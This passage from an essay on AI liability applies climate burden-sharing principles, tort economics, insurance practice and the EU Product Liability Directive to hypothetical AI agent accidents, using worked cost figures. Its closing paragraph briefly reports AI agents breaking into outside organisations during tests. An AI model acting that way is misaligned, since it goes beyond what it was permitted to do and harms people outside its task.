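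Moellendorf (2020), in *Responsibility for Increasing Mitigation Ambition*, starts from the right of poor countries to develop. China's electricity use per person rose eightfold between 1990 and 2015 as the country moved from low to high human development. Making poor countries pay to cut emissions could slow such development, so states that have already developed should bear most of the cost. Moellendorf therefore measures a country's capacity by its level of human development.

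These arguments give the baker limited support. Shue's principle divides a cost among parties who already have to contribute, so it doesn't explain why anyone has to. Moellendorf's protects the escape from poverty, which is far more important than a software start-up's survival. According to McLaughlin's *Climate Change Burden Sharing* (2019), Moellendorf also thinks that the responsibility to fix what one has broken is the wrong model for climate change, which calls for a new energy system. The baker's case differs because it is about fixing what somebody broke.

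Caney's argument by elimination transfers better. If the firms behind the flood are bankrupt, either the baker bears the loss or someone who can afford it does. But thousands of people can afford it, and the argument gives no reason to choose one over another. Kingston avoids this problem by applying the principle only to goals that states have jointly agreed to pursue. The United Nations, for example, sets dues for its general budget largely by national income, with a 22 per cent cap on each state's share that in practice affects only the United States. The three firms behind the flood agreed to run a building together for profit, so a similar argument might help to divide the bill among them, but it wouldn't apply to the bank.

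McLaughlin observes that critics of the capacity principle complain that it ignores who caused the problem, but rarely object to its logic. McLaughlin replies that, for climate change, ability to pay can stand in for historical responsibility because wealth and past emissions have been correlated. That reply is weak for AI, because the richest firm in a supply chain is usually the developer, whether or not its model had much to do with the harm.

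The victim may also be richer than the culprit. If the agent had flooded the bank, the capacity principle alone would make the bank pay for its own repairs, because it has far more money than the software firm.

Dividing a bill in proportion to wealth also weakens the incentive to be careful. Suppose the developer has assets of $1 billion, the facilities company $400,000 and the software firm $100,000. The developer would then pay $59,970 of the $60,000, the facilities company $24, and the software firm, which left out the check, $6.

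Shue considers the objection that people will produce less if the rich pay at higher rates. He replies that fairness and incentives are separate matters, that more production isn't always desirable, and that people who need some incentive don't need an unlimited one. This is a reasonable defence of progressive rates, but it doesn't address the different worry about incentives raised by the $6 bill, that small firms will take more risks with other people's property.

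### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply?

Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* proposes allocating liability according to both each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it. Courts could consider who had access to information such as safety test results, who could change the agent's design or operation, and who had the technical and financial means to take precautions or remedy the harm.

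Kolt prefers this test to one based mainly on culpability because firms could use an agent's autonomy as an excuse. Under the ordinary law of agency, a person's liability for what an agent does depends partly on how much control that person has. If this rule were applied naively to AI, a company could reduce its liability by supervising less. The facilities company could argue that it was hardly responsible for the flood because its staff had switched off the alarm, gone home and left the agent in charge.

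Both halves of the test often support charging the developer, which has the test results and the money. But they can conflict. The software firm could have prevented the flood with a few lines of code but can't pay for the damage. The developer can pay but may have had no simple fix. Kolt offers no formula for weighing the two.

A better-known test uses only the ability to prevent harm. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued for putting the cost of an accident on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party who could have avoided the accident at the lowest cost. That party will then buy precautions that cost less than the losses they would prevent.

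Suppose the agent runs 10,000 buildings, each with a 1 per cent chance a year of a $60,000 flood. The expected annual loss is $600 per building, or $6 million in all. The developer could prevent the floods by spending $1 million a year on extra training and testing, or $100 per building. Deployers could instead have someone check the sensors, at $400 per building. Both precautions cost less than the floods, but the developer's costs a quarter as much as the deployers' because one fix protects every user.

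If the agent runs only 1,000 buildings, the developer's fix costs $1,000 per building, which is more than the expected loss. The deployers' checks still cost $400 per building and are worth making. On these figures, the developer can prevent the harm more cheaply if the agent runs more than 2,500 buildings, and the deployers can if it runs fewer.

Deployers are also better placed to prevent harm when the danger depends on the setting. The facilities company knew that the building had a night alarm and a bakery next door, and the developer did not. A developer could train its model to stop and ask for confirmation whenever a reading looked old, but this would irritate the many users for whom an old reading does no harm, and leaving the alarm on in one building would be less disruptive.

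The software firm may sometimes have the cheapest fix. It knows that its agent opens valves, which the developer may not know, and it can send one update to all its customers.

It might not matter much whom the law charges if the parties could easily bargain. If the deployers of 10,000 buildings had to pay for floods, each could give the developer $100 to fix the model instead of spending $400 on sensor checks. But it is hard to get thousands of small companies to agree on a payment, especially when each can wait for the others to pay. They would probably spend $4 million on checks to avoid a problem the developer could fix for $1 million.

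Calabresi's test is meant to reduce the total cost of accidents, and it can give unfair results. If the baker could have saved the ovens by standing them on $40 metal feet, the baker might be the cheapest cost avoider and have to bear the whole loss. In 1972, Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff refined the test to place the loss on the party best able to compare the risk with the cost of avoiding it and act on that comparison. The revised test helps the baker, who had never heard of the agent. It also favours charging developers for hidden defects, because outsiders usually can't see their training data or full test results.

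### When a firm can't pay for the harm it risks

Charging the cheapest avoider works only if that party has enough to lose. Suppose a firm with $1 million in assets sells an AI agent that manages power for factories. Each year there is a 1 per cent chance that the agent will do $100 million of damage, so the expected harm is $1 million a year. But the firm can't pay more than it has, so its expected payment is 1 per cent of $1 million, or $10,000 a year.

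Lawyers call such a firm "judgment-proof" because it has too few assets to pay the damages a court could order. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) shows that this affects two decisions. First, the firm may take on a risky business that it should have stayed out of. If the agent earns the firm $200,000 a year, the firm gains by selling it, even though the expected harm to everyone else is five times as large. Second, the firm will take too little care. If halving the risk cost $8,000 a year, it would prevent $500,000 of expected harm but save the firm only $5,000, so the firm wouldn't do it.

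Strict liability can make this second problem worse. If the firm is liable only when it has been careless, spending the $8,000 frees it from liability altogether and saves the full $10,000, so the spending becomes worthwhile. Shavell finds that a negligence rule therefore gives firms with few assets a stronger reason to take care. But the victims of a careful firm then get nothing if an accident happens anyway.

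A firm like this has little reason to insure voluntarily. At a fair price, full cover would cost $1 million a year, and 99 per cent of that would pay for losses that the firm would never have borne. The law could require insurance instead. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) compares compulsory insurance with requiring firms to hold a minimum amount of assets. Suppose the law requires $10 million of cover, for which a fair premium is $100,000 a year. If the insurer can see how careful the firm is, halving the risk will cut the premium by $50,000, so the firm will be willing to spend $8,000 to do it.

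If the insurer can't observe the firm's precautions, it charges the same premium however careful the firm is. Insurance may then make the firm more careless, because the insurer pays for the damage. Even if an accident would bankrupt the firm anyway, the firm has slightly less to lose once it has paid the premium. Shavell notes that the Soviet Union banned liability insurance, apparently out of fear that it would weaken deterrence.

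An asset requirement doesn't make firms less careful in this way, but it keeps out small firms whose products would do more good than harm. Shavell also thinks neither requirement is usually desirable when the only people at risk are a firm's own customers, who can consider the risk before they buy, but this exception doesn't cover the baker.

Large developers can be judgment-proof too, if the harm is large enough. No company could pay for the damage from an AI-assisted pandemic. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been a catastrophe. The developer would then pay for the risk before a catastrophe occurred, while it could still afford to.

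### Collecting from whoever is solvent

Often one firm in the chain can pay when another can't. Suppose an AI system causes a $1 million loss, and a court finds the developer 10 per cent at fault and the deployer 90 per cent, but the deployer is insolvent and has no assets left to collect.

Under several liability, each party owes only its own share. The victim collects $100,000 from the developer and bears the other $900,000. Under joint and several liability, the victim can collect the full $1 million from the developer, which may then try to recover $900,000 from the deployer. Here it would recover nothing. The result changes if the deployer has some money:

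| Deployer's assets | Victim receives under several liability | Victim receives under joint and several liability | Developer's final cost under joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $300,000 | $400,000 | $1,000,000 | $700,000 |
| $900,000 or more | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |

Under several liability, the developer pays $100,000 in every row. Apart from legal costs, the choice between the rules matters only when somebody can't pay. It determines whether the victim or the solvent firm bears that risk.

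The developer can fairly complain that it was 10 per cent at fault and has to pay ten times its share. But the victim was not at fault at all, and under several liability would bear nine-tenths of the loss. One of them has to bear a loss that the deployer should have covered. The developer, unlike the victim, had some choice about dealing with the deployer and could have asked for proof of insurance.

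This reply is much weaker if the developer released an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's knowledge. The developer couldn't have vetted the deployer, so it was hardly better placed than the victim to guard against the deployer's bankruptcy. The only remaining reason to make the developer pay is that it can probably absorb the loss more easily than the victim.

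Joint and several liability is also less harsh on careful rich companies than a pure capacity principle. A developer with no share of the fault owes nothing, however rich it is, and the same is true of the bank. The contribution principle determines who pays, and ability to pay matters only when one of those payers can't cover its share.

Under this rule, a careless deployer still owes 90 per cent of the loss and can lose everything it has, so it has at least as much reason to take care as under several liability. The rule also gives the developer a reason to watch what its customers do. Shavell makes a similar point about extending liability to parties that have assets of their own and some control over the firm that does the damage. Such parties can insist on precautions that they can observe. When they can't observe precautions, they may raise their prices or refuse small customers, which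 would hurt careful start-ups.

A compromise is to divide an insolvent party's share among the solvent parties in proportion to their fault. Suppose the loss is $1 million, and the developer is 10 per cent at fault, an integrator 30 per cent and the insolvent deployer 60 per cent. The developer and the integrator split the deployer's $600,000 in the ratio of one to three, so the developer pays $250,000 in total and the integrator $750,000. The victim still recovers everything, and the developer doesn't have to pay for the integrator's lapses merely because it is richer.

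Any rule that charges firms more for being wealthy gives them a reason to look poor. A developer could sell its riskiest agent through a subsidiary that holds $1 million and rents everything else it needs from the parent. After an accident, the victims could recover only that $1 million. Courts sometimes "pierce the corporate veil" and make the owners of such a company pay, and legislators could make parent companies liable from the start. Shavell cites research suggesting that parties who expect this kind of liability may reduce their own capital. A minimum asset or insurance requirement is harder to avoid, because the subsidiary has to meet it before it can sell anything.

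### Buying capacity through insurance

Insurance lets a company with forty staff pay for a loss larger than the company's own worth. Many businesses have general liability policies, which cover damage the business does to other people's property. Until recently these policies rarely mentioned AI, so the facilities company's insurer would probably have paid for the damage to the baker's ovens as it would for damage from any other flood.

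Insurers have started to remove that cover. Verisk, whose standard wording many American insurers use, published optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026. The broadest removes cover for bodily injury, property damage, and personal and advertising injury, a category that includes defamation. A narrower version removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Because the agent in the flood case runs on a language model, an insurer that had adopted the broad exclusion would probably refuse the baker's claim. The facilities company might not discover until then that it wasn't covered.

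The insurer W. R. Berkley went further in 2025 with an "absolute" exclusion for policies that cover directors, professional errors and the management of benefit plans. It excludes nearly any claim arising from the use, development or deployment of AI. In November 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had all sought permission from US regulators to offer policies with AI exclusions, though AIG said it had no plans to use them.

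Specialist insurance for AI is available. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Toronto company, began offering policies through insurers at Lloyd's of London that pay for legal claims when an AI tool performs worse than expected. These policies might cover a chatbot whose accuracy fell from 95 per cent to 85 per cent, but they might not cover a model that had always confused old readings with new ones, because its performance would not have fallen.

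The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched publicly in July 2025, combines insurance for AI agents with audits against its own safety standard. Shavell's analysis supports this arrangement because an insurer that audits an agent can charge careful firms less. How well it works depends on whether the audits detect the failures that later cause claims.

Insurers are wary partly because AI failures can happen together. If floods in the 10,000 buildings are independent, an insurer can expect about 100 a year, at a fairly predictable cost of $6 million. But if one faulty model update causes them all, there may be no floods for 99 years and then 10,000 in one night, at a cost of $600 million. The average annual cost is the same, but only a very large insurer could survive the bad year. Industry-wide pools are one possible answer.

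Even leading developers have struggled to buy enough insurance. The *Financial Times* reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had cover of up to $300 million for new AI risks, though one person familiar with the policy said the amount was much lower. Anthropic's settlement with authors that year cost $1.5 billion, five times the $300 million figure. OpenAI had also considered setting aside investors' money to cover claims.

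The baker may have insurance too. Shavell points out that well-informed people would buy cover against being harmed by someone who can't pay, as many drivers do against uninsured motorists. A property policy that covers water damage would pay for new ovens within weeks, and the baker's insurer could then pursue the three firms. If the firms had neither assets nor cover, the insurer would bear the loss and might well raise the baker's premium the following year.

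## Combining the principles, with a worked example

The contribution principle is little help to victims when the firms that caused the harm can't pay. The capacity principle ignores how much each party contributed to the harm, which Page illustrates with Australia and Germany. Income per person was slightly higher in Australia in 2006 ($35,547 against $32,322), so on capacity alone each Australian should pay a little more towards climate costs than each German. But between 1900 and 2004 Germany emitted about 890 tonnes of carbon dioxide for every person living there in 2007, and Australia only about 580.

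Most philosophers who write about sharing climate costs combine principles, and Heyward describes three ways to do it. A principle can be a condition that parties must meet before they owe anything. The principles can be applied in order, so that one covers only what another leaves unpaid. Or each principle can have a weight, so that a party pays the weighted average of what it would owe under each.

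### A $12 million power surge

A company runs charging stations for electric lorries and lets an AI agent control how much power they draw. A small integrator built the agent on a developer's model. The agent shuts off every station at once, and the surge burns out equipment in 300 nearby businesses that have no dealings with any of the three firms. The businesses lose $40,000 each on average, or $12 million in total.

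Suppose engineers agree that the developer contributed 50 per cent to the loss, the integrator 20 per cent and the deployer 30 per cent. Since the agent's launch the developer has gained $1 million from it, the integrator $3 million and the deployer $8 million. The developer has $900 million available to pay, the integrator $1 million and the deployer $99 million. Each principle on its own, and then an equal mix of all three, produces these bills (in millions of dollars):

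| Rule | Developer | Integrator | Deployer | Unpaid because the integrator has only 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution | 6 | 2.4 | 3.6 | 1.4 |
| Benefit | 1 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| Capacity | 10.8 | 0.012 | 1.188 | 0 |
| Equal weights | 5.93 | 1.80 | 4.26 | 0.80 |

On the same facts, the developer's bill ranges from $1 million to $10.8 million, depending on the principle applied. The integrator can afford its share only under the capacity principle, where it owes $12,000 for a fifth of the damage. Under every other principle, someone has to decide who covers the amount the integrator can't pay.

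### Principles as conditions

Suppose a firm owes something only if it contributed to the loss, gained from the agent and has at least $5 million. The integrator has less than $5 million, so it owes nothing. The developer and the deployer then divide the loss. If they divide it by contribution, in the ratio of five to three, the developer pays $7.5 million and the deployer pays $4.5 million.

The victims get all their money back, but that depends on whether the firms made money. If the developer had lost money on the product, as fast-growing developers often do, it would not meet the condition about gains, and the deployer would owe the full $12 million. If the deployer had lost money too, nobody would owe anything. Mintz-Woo warns that schemes with several necessary conditions may leave too few parties to cover the cost. That could easily happen in a supply chain with only three firms.

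For a party to owe, Simon Caney's "poverty-sensitive polluter pays principle" requires only that it contributed to the harm and can pay without falling into poverty. The developer would then owe its share whether or not it had made a profit, which seems right.

The opposite approach makes any one condition sufficient. The deployer's customers would then owe something if they had gained from cheaper charging, and so would every rich company in the country, including those with no connection to the charging stations. Being rich works much better as a necessary condition than as a sufficient one.

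### Principles in order

Philosophers say one principle has "lexical priority" over another if we apply the second only after applying the first as far as possible. The name comes from dictionaries, which sort words by their second letter only when the first letters match.

Baatz's rule gives contribution this kind of priority, since beneficiaries pay only what contributors can't, up to their net gain and subject to a decent minimum.

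In the power surge case, the developer pays its $6 million, the deployer pays its $3.6 million, and the integrator pays the only $1 million it has. That leaves $1.4 million unpaid. The developer gained $1 million and the deployer gained $8 million, so they split the remainder in the ratio of one to eight. In total, the developer pays $6.16 million, the integrator $1 million and the deployer $4.84 million.

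This calculation counts the developer's $1 million gain from the product as still available to give up, even though the developer has already paid $6 million because of that product. Baatz's rule covers one agent who does the harm and another who benefits, so the problem doesn't arise there. In an AI supply chain, most of the firms that benefit also contributed to the harm. If what a firm pays as a contributor counts against its gain, the developer has nothing left to give up, while the deployer still has $4.4 million. The deployer then covers the whole gap, and the totals are $6 million, $1 million and $5 million. This reading seems closer to the rule's purpose, which is that nobody should have to give up more than they gained from harm that someone else caused.

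The decent minimum is also awkward to apply to firms. A company has no standard of living, so it may be acceptable to take everything the integrator has and let it close. If the integrator is a single programmer whose $1 million includes a family home, the minimum should protect some of that $1 million, and the others would have to pay the amount it protects.

Caney would instead cover the gap according to ability to pay, but he would give greater responsibility to people who are rich partly because of other people's harmful emissions or some other historical injustice. He thinks they have one less reason to refuse to help than people who came by their money fairly. Heyward notes that Caney leaves open what this greater responsibility amounts to. Based on ability to pay alone, the developer would pay $1.26 million of the $1.4 million.

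The order of the principles matters even more than the choice of a backup, as these totals show (again in millions of dollars):

| Order | Developer | Integrator | Deployer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contribution, then gain | 6.16 | 1 | 4.84 |
| Contribution, then whatever gain is left | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Contribution, then assets | 7.26 | 1 | 3.74 |
| Gain, then contribution | 2.25 | 1 | 8.75 |
| Assets first | 10.8 | 0.012 | 1.188 |

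If assets come first, the firms cover the whole loss straight away and no other principle ever applies.

Page objects that Caney gives no reason for putting historical responsibility ahead of capacity. One could just as well start with capacity and use contribution to correct the occasional unfair result. The objection is reasonable in the climate case, where nearly every country has contributed and most of the cost is still to come. It is weaker for an accident like the power surge, because only the firms that contributed to it have any particular connection to the victims, and a rule that starts with capacity would give the integrator almost no reason to check its next product.

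### If nobody could have known

Now suppose that all three firms were excusably ignorant of the risk, and that each owes its contribution share or its gain, whichever is smaller. Caney and Bell propose this limit. The developer's bill falls from $6 million to $1 million. The integrator's $3 million limit doesn't reduce what it owes, because its share is smaller, and it can pay only the $1 million it has. The deployer's gain exceeds its share, so it still pays $3.6 million. The victims receive $5.6 million and are left $6.4 million short, or about $21,000 per business.

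Mittiga objects that bringing benefit into the "polluter pays" principle in this way replaces it with "beneficiary pays" and abandons the idea that those who cause a problem should pay to fix it. The example supports his objection, because the developer did the most to cause the loss but pays less than a third of what the deployer pays.

The result is also odd under the benefit principle, because the deployer keeps $4.4 million of its gain while the victims are still $6.4 million short. If Baatz's rule were added, the deployer would have to pay that $4.4 million as well, and the victims would be only $2 million short.

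Caney would use ability to pay for the remainder here too, but that would nearly cancel the limit. If only these firms are available to pay, the developer has $900 million of their remaining $999 million, so it would pay $5.77 million of the missing $6.4 million. Its total would be $6.77 million, compared with $7.26 million if it had known about the risk. Being innocent would therefore save it about half a million dollars, which the equally innocent deployer would pay instead. The limit protects a rich firm only if someone else, such as the public, pays the remainder.

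### Principles with weights

A climate proposal called Greenhouse Development Rights, a project of the research group EcoEquity and the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI), divides costs among countries by weighting two of the principles. The second edition of the proposal, which Greenhouse Development Rights (2009) summarises, gives each country a "Responsibility and Capacity Indicator":

$$\text{RCI} = aC + bR, \qquad a + b = 1$$

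Here *C* measures the country's capacity and *R* its responsibility for emissions. The formula does not include benefit. The standard version weights *C* and *R* at 0.5 each. A country's share of the global cost is its share of the world's total RCI.

Capacity means each person's income above a threshold, which the second edition lowered from $9,000 to $7,500 a year. Baer, Athanasiou and Kartha explain in *The Right to Development in a Climate Constrained World* why the threshold applies to individual incomes and not to national averages. They imagine two countries, each with a million people and an average income of $5,000. In "Fairland" everyone earns $5,000. In "Unfairland" 98 per cent of people earn $3,000 and the other 2 per cent earn $103,000. Under a $9,000 threshold, Fairland has no capacity, while each rich resident of Unfairland has $94,000 of it.

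If the formula is applied to the power surge without a threshold, and with half the weight on each principle, the developer owes $8.4 million, the integrator $1.21 million and the deployer $2.39 million. The integrator still can't pay, because it has only $1 million. Capacity would need about 59 per cent of the weight to bring the integrator's bill down to that amount.

The first edition multiplied the two measures instead of adding them:

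$$\text{RCI} = R^{0.4} \times C^{0.6}$$

Baer and colleagues gave capacity the larger exponent because they thought charging a poor country more for its high emissions was less fair than charging a rich country more despite its low emissions. If the results are rescaled to total $12 million, the developer would owe $9.77 million, the integrator $0.11 million and the deployer $2.12 million. Multiplication sharply reduces the integrator's share because a very small value for either factor makes the product small. The project later switched to addition, which it found simpler and more reasonable for unusual countries, though the change made little difference to most.

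For AI harms, one advantage of the old formula is that it multiplies contribution by assets, so a party that contributed nothing owes nothing. Suppose a bank with $9 billion and no connection to the agent joins the list of possible payers. It would have 90 per cent of the total assets, so under the sum, with equal weights, it would owe 45 per cent of the loss, or $5.4 million, on the strength of its assets alone. Under the product it would owe nothing, because its contribution is zero. Anyone who prefers the sum needs a separate rule to keep the bank off the list.

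The threshold is harder to apply to AI. In the climate version it exempts emissions as well as income, so people below it owe nothing for the fuel they burn to cook and keep warm. Baer and colleagues distinguish these "survival" emissions from "luxury" ones. If the same exemption applied to small companies, the integrator would owe nothing for its part in the surge, but leaving out a safety check isn't much like heating a home. A small firm's lack of money is a reason to collect less from it, but what it did should still count.

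Weighting all three principles equally produces the last row of the first table, with the developer paying about half. A weighted average uses each firm's share of the total gain and ignores the size of that gain, so it loses the rule that nobody gives up more than they gained. If the firms had gained $1,000, $3,000 and $8,000, their bills would be the same, even though the benefit principle on its own would then raise only $12,000.

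There is also no obvious way to choose the weights. In the power surge case, the developer would argue for putting all the weight on benefit, and the other two firms would argue for putting it on capacity. Page thinks we can't rank the values of the three principles or trade them off against each other. If Page is right, a weighted average is the wrong method, because it lets the deployer's modest assets offset its large gain.

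The climate index instead leaves the choice to its users. SEI's *The Climate Equity Reference Calculator* lets them set the weights, how steeply obligations rise with income, and the year from which emissions count. Its designers say it doesn't produce a single correct result. Adjustable settings are useful in negotiations, where each side can see how much its preferred settings change the result, but a court dividing $12 million has to pick one answer.

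It also has to pick a date for calculating shares. The second edition of the climate proposal recalculates them over time, and in its projections China's share rises from 5.5 per cent in 2010 to 15.3 per cent in 2030. Recalculation suits a programme that runs for decades, but the businesses hit by the surge need a bill that stays the same. The choice of date matters because an integrator with $5 million on the night of the accident may have only $1 million by the trial.

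### When the customers keep the gain

Suppose that competition had forced the deployer to cut its prices, so that $6 million of its $8 million gain went to the 2,000 haulage companies that charge their lorries at its stations, an average of $3,000 each. The deployer would have gained only $2 million, although it would still have $99 million and would have contributed just as much to the surge.

Under the benefit principle, the customers now owe half of the loss. The next table (in millions of dollars) assumes that nobody bills them and that the other firms cover the integrator's shortfall only where the rule requires it.

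| Rule | Deployer pays, before the price cut | Deployer pays, after it | Victims go without, before | Victims go without, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit alone | 8 | 2 | 2 | 8 |
| Equal weights | 4.26 | 2.26 | 0.80 | 2.80 |
| Contribution, then gain | 4.84 | 3.91 | 0 | 0.93 |
| Contribution, limited to gain | 3.6 | 2 | 6.4 | 8 |
| Contribution, then assets | 3.74 | 3.74 | 0 | 0 |

The more a rule depends on gain, the more the victims lose from a price cut that had nothing to do with them. Only the rule that ignores gain is unaffected. Putting contribution first limits their loss, because gain then matters only for the integrator's $1.4 million.

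Once the price cut has shifted some of the gain to customers, the victims do worse if a firm's payments as a contributor count against its gain, even though this reading of Baatz's rule seemed fairer to the firms. The deployer has gained $2 million and paid $3.6 million, so it has no gain left to give up, and neither does the developer. Only the customers still have a gain, so they owe the full $1.4 million, which the victims will probably never receive.

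Under equal weights, leaving the customers out of the calculation doesn't solve the problem. The integrator's gain would then make up half of the firms' combined $6 million, where before it made up a quarter of $12 million. Its bill would rise from $1.80 million to $2.80 million because another company had cut its prices.

A limit based on gain could also tempt firms to give gains away. The deployer may have cut its prices to win customers from a rival, and those customers could be worth far more than $6 million in later years.

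### Could we do without the benefit principle?

Heyward argues that benefit is redundant in the mixed schemes that climate philosophers have proposed, and finds a problem with each of the three ways these philosophers use it.

Caney and Bell use the benefit principle to limit what ignorant contributors owe, but a limit based on ability to pay would do that better. Baatz uses it to cover what contributors can't pay, and Heyward responds by repeating Caney's question of why beneficiaries should wait. Page makes benefit the main principle, but in Heyward's view he does so by changing what it means to gain "at the expense of" someone. When Page criticises the contribution principle, he treats the expense as physical damage from climate change, which nobody can trace to a particular country. When he defends the benefit principle, he treats it as poorer countries' lost chance to grow by burning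 cheap fuel. Heyward thinks the contribution principle does about as well as the benefit principle if either meaning is used throughout.

Heyward calls the outcome "double or quits": either we treat benefit as a principle equal to contribution, or we drop it and rely on contribution and capacity. García-Portela (2022), in *Backward-Looking Principles of Climate Justice*, also considers the move from "polluter pays" to "beneficiary pays" unjustified.

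The power surge example gives a rough idea of what is at stake in the choice between "quit" and "double". Under "quit", contributors pay what they can and the shortfall is divided according to assets, so the developer pays $7.26 million, the integrator $1 million and the deployer $3.74 million. Under "double", the contribution and benefit bills are averaged and the integrator's shortfall is again divided according to assets. The developer then pays $5.03 million, the integrator $1 million and the deployer $5.97 million. The victims recover everything either way, and the choice only moves $2.23 million between the developer and the deployer, which are both solvent.

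That supports Heyward, at least from the victims' point of view, and so does the case of ignorance. With a limit based on means, the developer and the deployer can both afford their full shares, and the victims are $1.4 million short before anyone else contributes, compared with $6.4 million under the limit based on gain. The price cut makes no difference under this limit, because nobody has to measure a gain.

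The reason to keep the benefit principle is fairness among those who pay. Suppose the developer had gained the $8 million and the deployer only $1 million. Under the contribution and capacity principles alone, their bills would stay the same. After paying, the deployer would be $2.74 million behind instead of $4.26 million ahead. Anyone who thinks the deployer should pay less in this reversed case is relying on the benefit principle.

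A defender of Heyward can reply that a firm that caused 30 per cent of the damage should pay 30 per cent, whatever it earned. That is convincing for the deployer's own $3.6 million, but less so for the integrator's missing $1.4 million. The other two firms don't owe that money for lapses of their own, and it isn't clear why the deployer, which earned the most from the integrator's agent, should pay only a tenth of the missing sum.

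The customers are a weaker reason to keep the benefit principle. Without it, they owe nothing unless they can be charged for contributing to the harm. Mittiga would charge consumers for emissions, which makes sense when each purchase adds to the total. But the agent would have caused the same surge whether or not any one haulage company had charged its lorries there. A scheme without the benefit principle would therefore collect nothing from the customers, a loss of only about $3,000 each.

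The benefit principle is hardest to replace when someone has taken money out of a firm that later can't pay. The integrator gained $3 million and has $1 million left. Suppose it paid the other $2 million in dividends to an investor who played no part in running the firm and has no other money. The investor contributed nothing to the surge, so the contribution principle doesn't apply. If the investor, the developer and the deployer covered the $1.4 million gap in proportion to their assets, the investor would pay about $2,800. Under Baatz's rule, which divides the gap according to the gains people still hold, the investor would pay about $440,000. If only gains that came out of the integrator counted, the investor would pay the full $1.4 million and keep $600,000.

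This case also suggests an answer to Caney's question about why beneficiaries should wait. If the integrator had kept enough money to pay its $2.4 million share, the dividends would have been ordinary profits and the victims would have had no complaint about them. They have a complaint now because the money that should have paid for their equipment went to the investor. On this view, the claim on the investor exists only because the integrator can't pay, so it makes sense for that claim to come second. Benefit then has a smaller role than it would as an equal principle, but neither contribution nor capacity can fill that role.

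## How law and contracts divide the bill now

Insolvency law sometimes lets creditors recover dividends that a company paid out when it couldn't cover its debts. This is about as close as current law comes to making people pay merely because they gained. Nearly all the newer AI rules make firms pay for what they did. These rules differ mainly on whether a firm must have been careless to be liable, and on who pays if the firm can't.

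### Europe charges the makers

The most detailed of these rules is the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), usually called the Product Liability Directive. It applies to products that reach the market from 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 directive it replaces. A victim must prove the damage, a defect, and a causal link between them (Article 10), but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect (Article 7).

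Article 4(1) includes software in the definition of a product. Under Article 4(10), a manufacturer is anyone who develops a product, sells one under their own name, or develops one for their own use. In the flood case, the software firm is the agent's manufacturer. The developer's model is a component, even if the agent only calls it over the internet, because the agent can't work without it. Article 8(1) makes the maker of a defective component liable alongside the manufacturer. The developer has a defence if the fault lay in the agent's design (Article 11(1)(f)), and it would certainly point to the missing check.

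The facilities company owes nothing under the directive because it only used the agent, and the owner owes nothing either. The directive bases liability on who made the system, unlike the European Parliament's 2020 draft, which based it on who ran the system and benefited from it. The makers can't use the silenced alarm to reduce what they owe the victim, because Article 13 rules out reductions for a third party's actions.

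Under Article 8(2), anyone, including a user, who substantially modifies a product outside the manufacturer's control and then supplies it or puts it into service counts as its manufacturer. Under Article 4(18), a modification is substantial if it meets the threshold in product safety law. Where that law sets no threshold, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer didn't foresee in its original risk assessment, and must also create a new hazard or increase the risk. If the facilities company retrained the agent to run lifts as well as heating, the company would probably be liable for lift accidents, but it could still escape liability for a defect in a part it hadn't modified.

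AI systems also change after sale without anyone deliberately retraining them. DataGuidance, a legal research service, explains that a substantial change can come from a software update or from a system's continuous learning. The changed version then counts as newly supplied, which restarts the ten-year limit on claims in Article 17. Manufacturers can normally avoid liability for defects that arose after sale, but not if the defect came from software under their control or from their failure to provide a safety update (Article 11(2)).

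Suppose the water had ruined $60,000 of furniture in the flat next door. Under Article 12(1), the resident could collect all $60,000 from either the developer or the software firm. Article 14 lets the one that pays seek repayment from the other, but national law sets the shares. If a court used the shares from the Shapley calculation, a developer that had paid everything could recover $22,500 from the software firm. It might also recover $15,000 from the facilities company under ordinary negligence law. If the software firm were bankrupt, the developer would lose the $22,500. Firms are therefore liable because they contributed to the harm, but those that can pay also cover a bankrupt firm's share.

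Article 12(2) takes limited account of capacity. A manufacturer can't seek repayment from the supplier of a defective software component if the supplier was a small enterprise (under 50 staff, with turnover or assets of at most €10 million) and the contract waived the right. This could protect a start-up that sells a speech tool to a carmaker. It doesn't help the small firm in the flood case, because that firm built the giant's component into a product.

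Under Article 11(1)(e), a firm is not liable if the state of scientific and technical knowledge made the defect impossible to discover. The firm's own knowledge is irrelevant. Caney and Bell would still make an ignorant firm pay up to the amount it gained, but under this defence it pays nothing. Article 18 lets countries remove the defence within limits.

The directive has a large gap in its coverage of business losses. Only natural persons can claim, and Article 6 excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes. The baker would recover nothing for the ovens or for the six weeks of trade lost as a result. The 300 businesses in the power surge would also recover nothing for their equipment. All of them would have to rely on other national law, which usually means proving that somebody was careless.

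Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law (Article 22). If a state is late, a victim can't normally rely on the directive directly against a private company. But courts must interpret existing national law in line with the directive as far as possible, and the victim may have a claim against the state for the delay.

### The law that Europe dropped

The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and formally withdrew in October 2025, would have done more for the baker. It dealt with claims for carelessness under national law, which can cover damage to business property. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a defendant's carelessness caused what the system did. Articles 9 and 10 of the Product Liability Directive offer similar help with evidence,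 but only to people who can claim under that directive. The baker has to work out which firm's carelessness let the water in, but the firms hold the logs.

Calls for a replacement grew in the autumn of 2026, after AI agents broke into outside organisations during tests. In an interview for *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an AI policy non-profit, said that several members of the European Parliament, including Kim van Sparrentak, Brando Benifei and Axel Voss, had pointed to gaps in the law. They worry that people and businesses lack full protection when large AI companies run experiments that go wrong.

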